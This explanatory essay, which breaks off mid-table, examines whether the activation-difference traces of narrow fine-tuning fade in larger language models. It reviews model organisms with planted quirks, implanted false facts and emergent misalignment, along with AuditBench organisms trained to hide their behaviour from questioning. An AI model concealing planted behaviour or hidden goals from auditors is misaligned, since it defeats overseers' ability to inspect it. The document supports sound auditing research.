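# Whether the activation traces of narrow fine-tuning weaken in larger models

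## What traces does narrow fine-tuning leave, and why does model size matter?

Narrow fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained language model on data about a single subject or behaviour. Companies and researchers use it to adapt a model to a task, and safety researchers also use it to build models with a known oddity to test their tools on. As a side effect, the model's internal state shifts toward the subject of the new data, even when it processes unrelated text. Someone who can compare the model before and after fine-tuning can often tell what the new data were about. Most of the evidence comes from models that are small by current standards, and it is much less clear whether the effect fades in larger ones.

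### A model trained on bad cake advice

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, on documents that present false baking tips as professional practice. According to the documents, cakes should be baked at 450°F, made with butter straight from the freezer and a quarter cup of vanilla extract, and put in the freezer as soon as they come out of the oven. The standard training setup used 40,000 documents written by a language model, each about 500 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), for a total of roughly 20 million tokens on a single subject.

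The team then ran the original model and the retrained one over 10,000 samples of ordinary web text, not chosen for any connection with baking. They compared the two models' internal states at the first few tokens of each sample, averaged the differences and translated the result into words. The top word was "Culinary", with about half the probability. "Masterful" and the Korean words for "art" and "science" ranked lower. The team also added the averaged difference back into the retrained model while it answered everyday requests. When asked for a two-sentence joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model produced a title about science in a glass, followed by a method for baking a cake.

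A language model contains adjustable numbers called parameters, and the "1B" in a model's name means it has one billion of them. The parameters sit in a stack of layers. The model splits text into tokens and represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. Each layer computes something from these vectors and adds the result to them. Researchers call the running total for each token the residual stream, and its value at a given layer and position is an activation. An activation halfway up the stack reflects what the lower layers have computed about a token and the text before it.

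Fine-tuning changes the parameters. Activations exist only while the model processes a text, but since the parameters produce them, a change in the parameters shows up there. For the same text, layer and position, the activation difference is simply

δ = h(fine-tuned) − h(original)

where h is the activation. On any one text, δ is a jumble. Over 10,000 unrelated texts, whatever depends on the particular text mostly averages out, and what survives is an offset that the fine-tuned model adds more or less regardless of its input. The trace is the part of that average which reveals the fine-tuning subject. In the cake model the trace is strong enough that simple tools recover it.

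Most of the models in the study used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original parameters and trains small additions to them. LoRA confines the changes to a few directions, but that isn't what causes the trace. When Minder and colleagues retrained three small models by updating all parameters, the trace was slightly stronger. In Gemma 3 1B, it was so strong that they could read the subject from the fine-tuned model's activations alone, without subtracting the original model's activations.

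They attribute the traces to overfitting. Every training document is about cakes, so a constant bias toward cakes lowers the model's error on all of them, and training includes no other kind of text on which that bias would raise the error.

### Four families of model organisms

The cake model is a model organism, a model that researchers deliberately train to have some unusual property as a stand-in for properties that might arise unplanned. Because the researchers know what that property is, they can check the results of tools meant to find hidden behaviour in models. Minder and colleagues examined 33 organisms from four families, most of which other groups had designed.

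Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) implants a false fact in a model. A language model writes many documents that assert the fact, and the target model trains on them as if they were ordinary pretraining text. Besides the cake tips, the false facts concerned a Kansas abortion vote, the approval of a drug for the nerve disease ALS, Roman concrete, and a supposed habit among programmers of marking messy code with an "ignore below" comment. Emergent misalignment organisms train on harmful advice in one area (medicine, extreme sports or finance) and then misbehave in other areas too. The subliminal learning organism trains only on number sequences but develops a preference for cats. Taboo organisms train on a guessing game in which the model gives hints about a secret word without saying it.

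| Family | Models | Organisms |
|---|---|---|
| SDF false facts | Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen3 1.7B, Qwen3 32B | 20 |
| Emergent misalignment | Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B | 6 |
| Subliminal learning | Qwen2.5 7B | 1 |
| Taboo word game | Qwen3 1.7B, Gemma 2 9B | 6 |

Of the 33 organisms, 18 have fewer than 2 billion parameters, 10 have between 7 and 9 billion, and only 5 have 32 billion. Those 5 all belong to the false-fact family.

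The trace is readable in nearly all of the organisms. Minder and colleagues gave GPT-5, a language model from OpenAI, the words and sample texts they had extracted from the activation differences, let it ask the models five questions, and asked it to work out what the fine-tuning had been for. It got at least the broad subject right for 91% of the organisms, all but three. A second agent, which could ask fifty questions but had no access to the activations, did so for 39%. With the extracted material and no questions, the first agent still reached 82%. It also identified the preference for cats in the subliminal case without asking anything, although the training data there never mention a cat.

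*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* first appeared as a forum post in September 2025, then as a paper that October and a poster at ICLR 2026, a major machine-learning conference.

Broader training seems to leave fainter traces. Minder and colleagues ran the same analysis on chat-tuning, the broad training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. For Qwen3 1.7B, Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B, the difference between the raw and chat versions was hardly more informative than the activations of either version alone. The one exception was a group of seven Chinese phrases at a single position in Qwen3 1.7B, which may mean nothing. They also analysed three image-and-text models that another group had adapted to biomedical pictures, food or remote sensing. The datasets for these models are more varied than a set of documents about cake, and the trace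 was faint, though the agent could sometimes use it.

In another comparison, they subtracted the raw model from a chat model that had later been trained on false facts. The difference included the effects of all the chat-tuning as well as the false facts, yet the agent did about as well as before. The brief, narrow training at the end had left a stronger trace than the much broader chat-tuning before it.

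### Why the size of the model matters

People build model organisms in the hope that a tool that finds a planted oddity in a small model will also find an unplanted one in a large model that the public uses. This assumes that the organisms resemble deployed models closely enough for results to carry over, as *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) points out. But the organisms are usually small. That paper examined organisms with 1B to 8B parameters, and *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) trained 61 organisms on two base models of about a billion parameters each. The second paper concedes that models of this size are probably too small for the more sophisticated behaviours that worry safety researchers, and calls replication at larger scale an important next step.

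A strong trace makes this gap more troubling. Suppose a team compares two inspection tools on the cake model. One can detect only a constant offset in the activations, while the other can identify how the model computes its answers about ovens and butter. Both will report "baking" and score well. If the offset shrinks in larger models, the first tool will stop working there. The original benchmark would not have revealed this weakness, because its scores would have measured the strength of the trace in small models.

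Researchers already guard against a version of this problem in what model organisms say. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri et al., 2026) argues that a model that readily admits its planted behaviour is a poor test of an auditing tool because it is too easy to detect, so its organisms are trained to resist direct questions. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum et al., 2025) found that models with implanted facts often revealed them when asked whether they held any surprising beliefs. The training documents had often called those facts surprising. An activation trace is a similar shortcut to detection, but it is inside the model, so a test based on conversation will miss it.

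If the trace instead stays just as readable at any size, then comparing activations is a way to find out, with little compute, what a large model was recently fine-tuned on, and small model organisms are a fair guide to how well this works. But even with a strong trace, the method needs a copy of the model from before the fine-tuning, and Szablewski and colleagues point out that many frontier models have no natural reference model.

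### Size and dilution are separate questions

A model organism fine-tuned on cake baking differs from a frontier model in at least two ways. It has far fewer parameters, and its final training covered one subject rather than many. If a tool works on the organism but fails on the frontier model, either difference could be responsible.

A weaker trace in a larger model can come from how the model was trained rather than from its size. Wang and colleagues scored models on a scale where 1 means that a model's activations are no more informative about its fine-tuning than the original model's. Model organisms with 1B parameters, fine-tuned on synthetic documents about cake baking, scored about 0.75 to 0.78. They then built their own organisms on Llama 3.1 8B, with planted biases in medical reasoning such as a tendency to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis when the patient is a woman. These had almost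 no trace, scoring at least 0.989, including versions trained without any unrelated data.

The two results appear to show a trace vanishing between 1B and 8B, but they are weak evidence about size because the small and large organisms come from different projects. Minder and colleagues easily read traces in organisms built on the same Llama 3.1 8B, including one trained on bad medical advice, so neither size nor the general subject of medicine can explain how the clinical organisms differ from theirs. The training data and the planted behaviour did differ. The clinical organisms learned only to pick a particular option in multiple-choice questions, which may shift a model toward a subject much less than training on thousands of passages of advice does, though this is a guess.

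Organisms of the same size can also differ a great deal in readability, depending on how they acquired the behaviour. Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the training of models of around 1B parameters so that those with the same planted quirk would show it about equally often. They then measured how often an activation oracle (a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations) led an investigator to the quirk. The average was 41.1% for organisms trained directly and 16.3% for organisms that had picked up the quirk by imitating the outputs of a directly trained model.

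The question therefore has to be split in two. One part is whether the trace weakens as the parameter count rises, with the training data and method unchanged. The other is whether it weakens when unrelated text dilutes the training data, with the model unchanged. Direct experiments on dilution have produced conflicting results about how reliable the effect is. A clean test of size would train several models from one family on identical documents, check that they had all learned the false facts equally well, and then compare their traces.

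If dilution weakens the trace, researchers can make small model organisms more realistic by changing the training data, which is easy. If parameter count weakens it, better data will not be enough, and they will also have to test their tools on large model organisms.

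## How is a trace read, and what would count as a weaker one?

Minder and colleagues' method, the Activation Difference Lens (ADL), reduces the comparison of two models to five vectors, then turns them into lists of words, altered answers and a written guess about the training data. Each step has its own settings and ways of failing, so "the trace is weaker" can mean several different things.

### From 10,000 texts to five vectors

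For the first five tokens of each of the 10,000 web texts, the team records both models' activations at the middle layer, where they expect the richest representations. The average difference at position j is

δ̄(j) = (1/N) · Σ [h(fine-tuned, text i, position j) − h(original, text i, position j)]

where the sum runs over all the texts and N is 10,000. They keep the positions separate, which gives five vectors per organism.

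In these models, later tokens can't influence earlier ones. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) points out that only the first five tokens of each text therefore have to pass through the models. That comes to 50,000 tokens per model, compared with about 20 million used to train the cake organism.

The choice of five positions is partly a matter of convenience. In three small models, Minder and colleagues followed the trace out to 128 positions and found that later positions generally carried less information, though still some. The best position differed between organisms, so they report the highest score among the positions.

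### Turning a vector into words

The simpler of the two word readouts is Logit Lens. A language model's last step normalises the final activation and multiplies it by a matrix with one row for every token in the vocabulary, which gives each token a score. Logit Lens applies that last step directly to the difference and skips all the layers in between:

p = softmax(W · norm(δ̄))

Here W is the matrix, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If the difference points in the output direction for "cake", then "cake" gets one of the highest probabilities.

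This shortcut assumes that a concept lies along the same direction in the middle layer as in the final one. Petrowitsch and colleagues explain that this may not hold, because the intermediate layers can rotate, amplify and mix information before it reaches the output. They cite earlier work in which Logit Lens was unreliable in early layers and failed entirely on some models, and in which activation statistics differed more between layers that were further apart. Larger models usually have more layers, so their middle layer is more layers away from the output, and Logit Lens could return fewer relevant words from a large model even if the trace were just as strong.

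Petrowitsch and colleagues tried to fix this on a model with 4 billion parameters. Before decoding, they multiplied the difference by a matrix that approximates the average effect of the remaining layers. The target word then ranked higher in the list when the fine-tuning had planted a fixed reply or a favourite topic, but not when it had taught the model to comply with harmful requests. Whether changing the decoder helps seems to depend on what the fine-tuning taught.

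Patchscope decodes the difference using the model's own remaining layers. The fine-tuned model receives a prompt made of repeated words (man → man, 1135 → 1135, hello → hello) followed by a lone question mark. The team replaces the middle-layer activation at the question mark with a scaled copy of the difference and records which tokens the model predicts next. The example words affected the result, so the team uses three prompts with different words and keeps only the tokens that rank in the top 16,384 for all three. Patchscope produced more relevant words than Logit Lens did.

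Minder and colleagues score a word list by its token relevance, the share of its top 20 tokens that relate to the fine-tuning subject. GPT-5 mini judges relevance from a description of the fine-tuning and the 100 most frequent tokens in the fine-tuning data, excluding common English ones. It judges each list three times in shuffled order, and a token counts only if it passes all three times. At the best position, Patchscope scored between 20% and 80%, depending on the organism type and model.

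A score like this needs a baseline, because some words would appear even without the fine-tuning. To get one, the team also decodes each model's average activations without subtracting anything. For example, every text given to Gemma 3 1B starts with a marker, and Patchscope turned the activation at that marker into programming words even in the original model. The judge counted many of those words as relevant for the organism trained on false claims about code comments. The team left that organism out of its summary of the token scores.

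### Steering with the difference

The team steers the fine-tuned model by adding a multiple of the difference vector at every token position as it writes. The model answers 20 fixed requests, such as one for a dinosaur birthday party plan or a riddle about a shadow. If the vector encodes the subject of the fine-tuning, the answers shift toward that subject.

To measure the drift, they use an embedding model, which represents texts as vectors so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. They compare the steered answers with 500 samples of the fine-tuning data and average the cosine similarity over all pairs. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The unsteered answers serve as the baseline. For a sense of scale, they also compute how similar the fine-tuning samples are to one another.

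Steered text picks up the style of the training data as well as its subject. The cake model's answer to the joke request read like the opening of a baking manual, and this resemblance raises the score even if the answer contains no false facts. The measure also works only if the training data resemble what the model learned. The team skipped it for the cat organism because that model was trained on number sequences, which look nothing like an answer about cats.

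### The agent and its grades

Word lists and similarity scores don't show whether someone who didn't know the subject of the fine-tuning could identify it. The GPT-5 agent tests this by describing the fine-tuning without any hint about the subject. It receives the top 20 tokens from both Logit Lens and Patchscope for all five positions, and one steered and one unsteered answer to each of the 20 requests.

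Each query sends one prompt to both the original and the fine-tuned model. Agents with ADL material were allowed zero or five queries. The comparison agents, which saw only ordinary answers from the fine-tuned model, were allowed zero, five or fifty. The team ran each set-up five times and averaged the grades.

GPT-5 mini is given the true objective and grades each description from 1 to 5. A 1 means the description contains nothing correct, and a 2 roughly means it gets the broad subject right. The criteria for higher grades depend on the family of organisms. For false facts, a 3 requires the exact topic and at least one key fact in general terms. The cake organism has seven key facts, so a 5 requires six of them in general terms, including at least two in exact detail. For the cat organism, a 5 only requires saying that the model was trained to love cats.

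In one example the team printed, the agent described the cake model as fine-tuned for technical culinary instruction, with an emphasis on scientific cooking terms, and got a 3. The cat model got a 5. These two grades can't show that the cat trace is stronger. Similarly, if the 1B models were trained on false facts and the 7B models on something else, a difference in their average grades wouldn't show an effect of size.

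High grades were much rarer than correct broad subjects, since the trace usually reveals the subject but less often the details. With five queries and the ADL material, the agent averaged a grade of at least 4 on 30% of the organisms. The best comparison agent, with fifty queries, did so on 1%.

### Readable is not the same as large

None of these readouts depends on the length of the difference vector. Logit Lens's normalisation step divides the vector by its own size, so a vector one-tenth as long gives the same list of words.

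For Patchscope and steering, Minder and colleagues deliberately remove the difference's original length by rescaling it to the average length of the fine-tuned model's activations at the same layer. They leave the first three tokens out of that average because their activations are often abnormally large. As a result, a small difference and a large one that point in the same direction enter the readout as the same vector.

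Next they tune the strength by running Patchscope with 30 multipliers between 0.5 and 200. GPT-5 mini, which is not told the subject of the fine-tuning, picks the multiplier whose word list contains the largest group of related words. The best of 30 lists will look more coherent than a typical one, which is another reason to compare it with the baselines. Petrowitsch and colleagues wanted to avoid model judges, which left them no way to choose a multiplier, so they kept all 150 lists per model, one for each combination of position and strength.

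The team uses a binary search to find the highest steering strength at which the model's text stays coherent. At each strength tested, the model writes ten answers, and the strength passes if GPT-5 nano, a small language model, judges at least eight of them coherent. The team does this for three prompts and averages the results.

The limit varies with the model, and smaller models generally ended up with lower steering strengths than larger ones. A steering score from a 32B model may therefore reflect stronger steering than a score from a 1B model, even relative to typical activations. If a larger model's trace were somewhat less clean, the stronger steering might compensate, and the change would not show up in the similarity score.

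This design suits the purpose of Minder and colleagues, who wanted to know whether the activations reveal the subject of the training. An investigator with that aim is free to amplify the trace. ADL scores can show that a trace in a larger model is still readable, but not that it is as strong as in a smaller one.

The choice of judge adds some uncertainty. When the team repeated the token judgements with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini marked the most tokens as relevant and Claude the fewest. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the three judges scored 0.65 on tokens, 0.55 on the choice of Patchscope multiplier, and 0.81 on the agent's grades. All three found many more relevant words in the difference than in the baselines, so the existence of the trace doesn't depend on the judge, though a gap of a few percentage points between two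 model sizes might. The team also left the false-fact organisms on Qwen3 32B out of the comparisons of token judgements and multipliers, so those comparisons don't cover the largest models in the study.

### Signal, noise and what averaging can do

The difference on a single text can be split into three parts:

δ(text) = b + c + s(text)

The subject bias b is the trace. Like b, the constant shift c is the same on every text, but it comes from something else, such as a general change in style. The scatter s varies from text to text and averages to zero over many texts. The signal-to-noise ratio is the length of b divided by the length of everything else that remains in the average.

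Suppose, with numbers chosen for illustration rather than taken from any model, that the bias has norm 1, the scatter on each text has norm 20, and there is no constant shift. On any one text, the scatter is 20 times as large as the bias. Averaging over many texts largely cancels the scatter, because it points in a different direction each time. When independent scatter vectors are summed, their squared lengths add on average. Each has a squared length of 400, so the sum of 10,000 of them has a squared length of about 4 million and a length of about 2,000. Dividing by 10,000 gives an average scatter of about 0.2. The bias is the same on every text, so its average is still 1, and the ratio of bias to scatter is about 5.

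The leftover scatter is the scatter on one text divided by the square root of the number of texts. If a larger model had half the bias and the same scatter, the ratio of bias to leftover scatter would drop to 2.5. Using 40,000 texts would halve the leftover scatter to 0.1 and restore the ratio to 5. This takes four times the computation, which is trivial when each text contributes only five tokens.

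Other training might also add a constant shift of norm 3. Because this shift is the same in every text, averaging over more texts does not reduce it. The table assumes that the three parts are at right angles to one another. Its last column gives the cosine similarity between the average difference and the bias, the measure that matters once ADL has rescaled the vector.

| Bias | Constant shift | Texts | Norm of average difference | Signal-to-noise ratio | Similarity to the bias |
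|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10,000 | 1.02 | 5 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 10,000 | 0.54 | 2.5 | 0.93 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 40,000 | 0.51 | 5 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 3 | 10,000 | 3.17 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 10,000 | 3.05 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 40,000 | 3.04 | 0.17 | 0.16 |

Without the constant shift, halving the bias nearly halves the norm of the average difference but hardly changes its direction, so ADL would barely detect the loss. With the shift, halving the bias lowers the norm by only about 4% but halves the average difference's similarity to the bias, so someone who measured only norms would miss the loss.

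Real readouts have no sharp cutoff at a given ratio, because noise does harm only if it decodes into words that crowd out the relevant ones. Minder and colleagues tested a case close to the lower half of the table. They compared a raw model with a chat model that had later learned false facts, so the chat-tuning acts as the constant shift. Token relevance and steering similarity were lower than in the usual comparison, but the subject of the false facts remained clearly visible. One likely reason is that chat-tuning by itself produced hardly any readable words in their tests. Even a large shift can leave "cake" near the top of the list if it decodes into few readable words.

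Extra texts may also help less than the example suggests. In a model that starts every text with the same marker, the activation at the marker can't depend on the text that follows. The difference there doesn't vary between texts, so 10,000 texts give the same result as one. If the trace at that position is hard to read, the cause must be a constant shift, a small or unclear bias, or the decoder.

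### Four meanings of "weaker"

In the most literal sense, a weaker trace is a smaller difference vector. Activation norms vary between models, so a fair comparison divides the norm of the average difference by the typical activation norm at the same layer. This ratio can be computed without a judge or a decoder, but it includes the constant shift and the leftover scatter along with the bias. A large model could therefore have a large relative difference that contains little information about the subject.

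A trace can also count as weaker if its readouts are poorer, with a lower share of relevant tokens or less similarity between steered answers and the training data. The layer where the trace is strongest can depend on which of these is measured. When Minder and colleagues repeated the analysis at four depths in Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.2 1B, token relevance rose toward the last layer, while steering worked best at the middle layer and got worse after it.

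A low score can also come from the decoder, even when the trace itself is good. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a tool that turns activation differences into written descriptions rather than single tokens. It named the secret word for most of the organisms trained on the Taboo guessing game, but did worse than ADL on the organisms trained on harmful advice. This may be because its descriptions put labels for the format of the text ahead of its subject.

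Lower agent grades are the most practical sense of a weaker trace because they show whether an investigator would still find the answer, but they are also the least direct measure of the activations. In the comparison with the raw model, the word and steering scores fell without a significant change in the grades. Grades can also drop sharply while some of the trace remains. When the team mixed the fine-tuning data with an equal amount of unrelated text, no agent averaged above 2, but relevant tokens never completely disappeared in Qwen3 1.7B.

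An agent can also get a good grade without a trace. Agents without any ADL material did very well on the Taboo organisms, because those models openly talk about the game when asked. More queries can also hurt. On the three image-and-text models, the agent with ADL material and no queries clearly beat the best comparison agent, but with five queries it did no better than the comparison agents. It often started with the right idea, then dropped it while asking the models about pictures it couldn't send.

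The agent's abilities affect the result in ways that are hard to predict. GPT-5 Chat is a weaker model than GPT-5 and doesn't reason at length before answering. Yet in a single run with ADL material and five queries, it scored at least a 4 on 60% of the organisms, twice the share that GPT-5 reached with the same traces. Grades from different studies are therefore a poor basis for comparing models of different sizes, unless the agent, query budget and rubric all match.

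The last meaning comes from crosscoders, which are sparse dictionaries that break the activations of two models into a large set of learned features, called latents, some of which may belong to only one of the models. In this sense, a weaker trace would yield fewer latents about the subject of the fine-tuning. The count is a poor measure of strength, because one strong bias might appear as a single latent or split across several, and a single latent would still count as one as the bias faded, until the crosscoder stopped picking it up. A crosscoder can also include a constant term for each model, which may absorb a fixed offset without using any latent. It could then find no latents about the subject even when ADL reads the subject easily.

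The most convincing sign of a weaker trace in larger models would be a fall in both the relative norm and the readouts, in models that had learned the same facts equally well. If only the norm falls, the subject may be just as easy to read as in smaller models. A fall in the readouts alone may be due to the decoder, so it would make sense to try another layer or decoder before concluding that the trace is weaker.

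## What do the results from 1B to 32B parameters show about size?

Minder and colleagues report readable traces in models from 1B to 32B parameters, but they did not design their study to isolate the effect of size. Their results are good evidence that a 32B model can carry a readable trace, but much weaker evidence on whether the trace is fainter at 32B than at 1B, because the model family, the kind of fine-tuning and the grading rubric often change with model size.

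### Which organisms exist at which size

| Model | Parameters | False facts | Taboo | Emergent misalignment | Subliminal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 1B | 5 | – | – | – |
| Llama 3.2 | 1B | 5 | – | – | – |
| Qwen3 | 1.7B | 5 | 3 | – | – |
| Qwen2.5 | 7B | – | – | 3 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8B | – | – | 3 | – |
| Gemma 2 | 9B | – | 3 | – | – |
| Qwen3 | 32B | 5 | – | – | – |

Only the false-fact organisms on the two Qwen3 models, at 1.7B and 32B parameters, let us compare clearly different sizes within one model family. There is no false-fact organism between those sizes. The Taboo organisms also come in clearly different sizes, but the 1.7B model is Qwen3 and the 9B model is Gemma 2. The emergent misalignment organisms all have 7B or 8B parameters, and the cat organism exists at only one size.

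Charting the agent's grades against parameter count would be misleading, because high grades are easier to get on the organisms in the middle of the size range. For an organism trained on harmful advice, the agent gets a 4 if it names the topic and notes that something about the training looks unsafe. For one trained on a false fact, the agent must identify roughly a quarter of the key facts in general terms, or a tenth of them in exact detail, to get a 4.

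The paper's text repeatedly calls one of the false-fact models "Llama 3.2 8B", which conflicts with this table and with the figures and other passages, where it is Llama 3.2 1B. The team's earlier forum post, *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces* (Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues, 2025), has the same inconsistency. 1B is almost certainly right, since Meta never released an 8B Llama 3.2 model. A reader who relied on the 8B label would think the study had a false-fact model in the middle of the size range.

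The other conflict is about which organisms the team trained at 32B, the largest size. An appendix on how the team judged the coherence of steered text mentions emergent misalignment organisms on Qwen3 32B, but the main list doesn't include them. This may be a slip for one of the 7B or 8B models, or the team may have trained extra organisms. There is a hint of extra organisms in another appendix, where the plot labels for two comparisons of judges include Qwen3 32B even though the team left out the false-fact organisms on that model. Either way, the main results at 32B come from five false facts in one model.

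### What the scores imply at 32B

The token relevance scores of 20% to 80% mean that between 4 and 16 words in a list of 20 were relevant. Each score is an average for one pairing of organism family and model, so the false-fact organisms on Qwen3 32B averaged at least 4 relevant words. The forum post also reports that the share was significantly above the baselines for every organism, so the trace is still present at 32B. But the range doesn't show whether the trace weakens with size, since it is consistent with a fall from 16 relevant words in a small model to 4 in the large one, or with a rise of the same size.

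The paper shows individual models' scores only in charts, so readers can't calculate the exact difference between the 1.7B and 32B models. The team has published its code, so another group could rerun the analysis and report the exact scores.

The agent results give a firmer lower bound for the 32B organisms. With the ADL material and five queries, GPT-5 missed the broad subject of only three organisms. Even if all three were 32B organisms, it still found the broad subject of the other two at that size.

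GPT-5 Chat's results give a tighter bound. With five queries, it missed the broad subject of only one of the 33 organisms, so it found the subject of at least four of the five 32B organisms. Without queries it missed two, so it found at least three of the five. Given fifty queries but no ADL material, the same model found the subject of only 4 of the 33. These numbers come from a single run, but GPT-5 Chat was the weaker of the two OpenAI agents, so the clues at 32B can't have been very hard to interpret.

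High grades are less informative about size. One published example of a 5 is the 7B organism trained on risky financial advice, whose word list included "stocks", "options" and "investments". GPT-5 described it as trained on speculative investing, with a bias toward high-risk strategies. An equally clear trace of the cake documents would not have earned a 5, because most of the false baking tips would still have been missing. Results were uneven even among the six harmful-advice organisms, which were all about the same size. Without queries, the agent reliably detected misaligned training data or odd behaviour in three of them.

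### Qwen3 1.7B against Qwen3 32B

The two Qwen3 models are the closest the study comes to a controlled comparison. They belong to the same family, and one team member designed the training process and trained both on the same five false facts. The agents and the rubric were also the same. The most obvious difference is that one model has nearly 19 times as many parameters as the other.

Staying within a family also makes the word lists easier to compare, because models from different companies split words into tokens differently, which can change a token relevance score. The judge accepts a recognisable fragment, such as "constitu" when the subject is constitutional law, but rejects common word endings. A model that splits the subject's vocabulary into short, generic pieces could therefore score lower than one with an equally strong trace and longer tokens.

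Both Qwen3 models have readable traces, and the team's statistical analysis of the agent grades found no credible shift for either model. With only five facts, a difference between the models would have to be large to be detectable. Suppose, for illustration, that the gap between the two models' grades varies from fact to fact with a standard deviation of 0.8. The 95% confidence interval for the average gap would then extend about one full grade in each direction, so if the 32B model scored half a grade lower on average, we could not distinguish that drop from chance.

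Reading the five token positions is closer to reading the same vector several times than to making five separate measurements. In a reply under the forum post, a member of the team compared the average differences across the first 256 positions in the cake organism on Qwen3 1.7B. Only the difference at the first token pointed in a notably different direction, and after that the differences soon converged.

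A comparison of one small and one large model also can't separate the effect of size from the peculiarities of either model, and the same training can affect even models of similar size differently. For three false-fact models of 1B to 1.7B, Minder and colleagues replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activation that lies along the trace with the original model's value. They then measured how well the model predicted ordinary web text. Predictions improved in Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.2 1B but got slightly worse in Gemma 3 1B. According to the team, fine-tuning had moved Gemma's representations much further from the original, so replacing activations along almost any direction did damage. Qwen3 also comes in 4B and 8B versions, and training those on the same documents would fill in two of the missing sizes.

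It is also unclear whether the two Qwen3 models learned the false facts equally well, because the paper reports False Fact Alignment (FFA) scores for the three small false-fact models but not for Qwen3 32B. FFA measures how well a model has learned the false facts by averaging three tests. In the first, the model chooses between a true and a false answer. In the second, it answers an open question, and a language model judges whether the answer supports the true or the false version. In the third, it reads descriptions of both versions and reasons about which is more likely.

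Differences in how well the models learned the facts could distort the comparison across sizes, because the trace and the learning tend to change together. When the team trained Qwen3 1.7B on fewer documents about cake or the Kansas vote, both the trace and the FFA score fell. If the 32B model learned the facts more thoroughly than the small model from the same 40,000 documents, its trace might look just as strong even if larger models have weaker traces at equal levels of learning. If it learned them less thoroughly, the comparison would make its trace look weaker than it would at equal levels of learning.

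It isn't clear what would count as equal training for the two models. If the standard setup applied to both, each saw roughly 20 million tokens per fact, but the larger one saw about 19 times fewer tokens per parameter. Matching the models on FFA would avoid having to choose between measuring training in documents and in documents per parameter.

In early experiments, which the team described in the same forum discussion, they added the activation difference to the original model instead of the fine-tuned one. The original model wrote scientific-sounding documents about baking cakes, but without the false facts. The difference seems to carry the subject and style, while the fine-tuned model's parameters supply the false details. A large model that can recite those details fluently might therefore give the agent more revealing steered text to read than a small one, and so lead to a higher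 grade, even if its trace were no stronger.

### What the regression can and can't detect

Minder and colleagues also fitted a regression to the agent grades, to estimate how much each part of the set-up affects them. It includes grades for descriptions by two agents, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and three judges graded each description three times. Because the grades are ordered steps, the team used an ordered logistic model. In its usual form, for each grade k,

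log [P(grade above k) / P(grade k or below)] = η − c(k)

Here η is the sum of the effects of ADL access, the query budget, the model under inspection, the organism family, the agent and the judge. The thresholds c(k) let the steps between grades differ in difficulty, which suits these rubrics. An effect of 0.7 roughly doubles the odds of scoring above any given grade.

The Bayesian analysis gives each effect an interval that contains 95% of its estimated probability, and the team calls an effect credible if this interval excludes zero. ADL access had the largest positive effect, and more queries also helped. The choice between GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made no credible difference. The effects of the inspected models varied, but most of their intervals included zero, and only Gemma 2 9B was modestly lower.

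Size could still matter, because an interval that includes zero may also include effects large enough to care about. More importantly, these model effects don't measure the strength of the trace. The predictors the team lists include one effect for ADL access and one for each model, but no interaction between the two. Each model's effect therefore describes how well agents did on that model overall, including agents that never saw its activations.

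If the trace faded as models grew, ADL would give less of an advantage on larger ones. The overall grades might not show this, as an invented example shows. The team tested two set-ups with ADL material and three without, and the last column weights them equally.

| Model | Average grade with ADL | Average grade without ADL | Advantage from ADL | Average over the five set-ups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
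| Small | 3.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Large | 2.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2.2 |

The advantage has shrunk by two-thirds, but the overall average has risen slightly because the large model's responses in conversation reveal more in this example. A regression without the interaction would show the large model to be no harder to diagnose than the small one. Adding the interaction would need no new experiments, since the team already ran agents with and without the ADL material.

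Gaps in the table of organisms also make some models hard to compare. The false-fact and Taboo organisms were made from Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.2 1B, both sizes of Qwen3, and Gemma 2 9B, while the emergent misalignment and cat organisms were made from Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. No model or model family appears in both groups. If grades on the 7B and 8B organisms were all one step higher, we couldn't tell from the data whether the models or the kind of fine-tuning was responsible. A Bayesian regression would still divide the difference between the two, but the division would depend on its starting assumptions, which usually pull effects toward zero in this type of regression. The estimates for the 7B and 8B models are therefore almost no evidence of how they compare with models of 1B or 32B.

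Gemma 2 9B is the only model with a credible effect, and that effect rests on a narrow comparison. All three of its organisms play Taboo, with the secret words "smile", "leaf" and "gold", and the only other Taboo organisms are the three on Qwen3 1.7B with the same words. The lower grades could mean that the trace is weaker at 9B than at 1.7B, but they could equally reflect a difference between Gemma and Qwen. Taboo organisms often discuss the game openly, so the Gemma versions may have revealed less in their replies to the agents, including agents without ADL. If the trace weakened steadily with size, Qwen3 32B should also have low grades, but the regression found no credible drop there.

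The team fitted a similar regression to the relevance of individual words, and some of its model effects were weak but credibly different from zero. This regression doesn't settle whether traces weaken with size either, because it leaves out the false-fact organisms on Qwen3 32B. Its model effects also pool words decoded from the activation differences with words decoded from the baselines, so a model whose ordinary activations happen to decode into relevant words would score higher without having a stronger trace.

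### What the ablations rule out

Minder and colleagues ran several ablations, which repeat an experiment with one part changed or removed. These help us judge which differences between the organisms could be mistaken for an effect of size.

| What the team varied | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|
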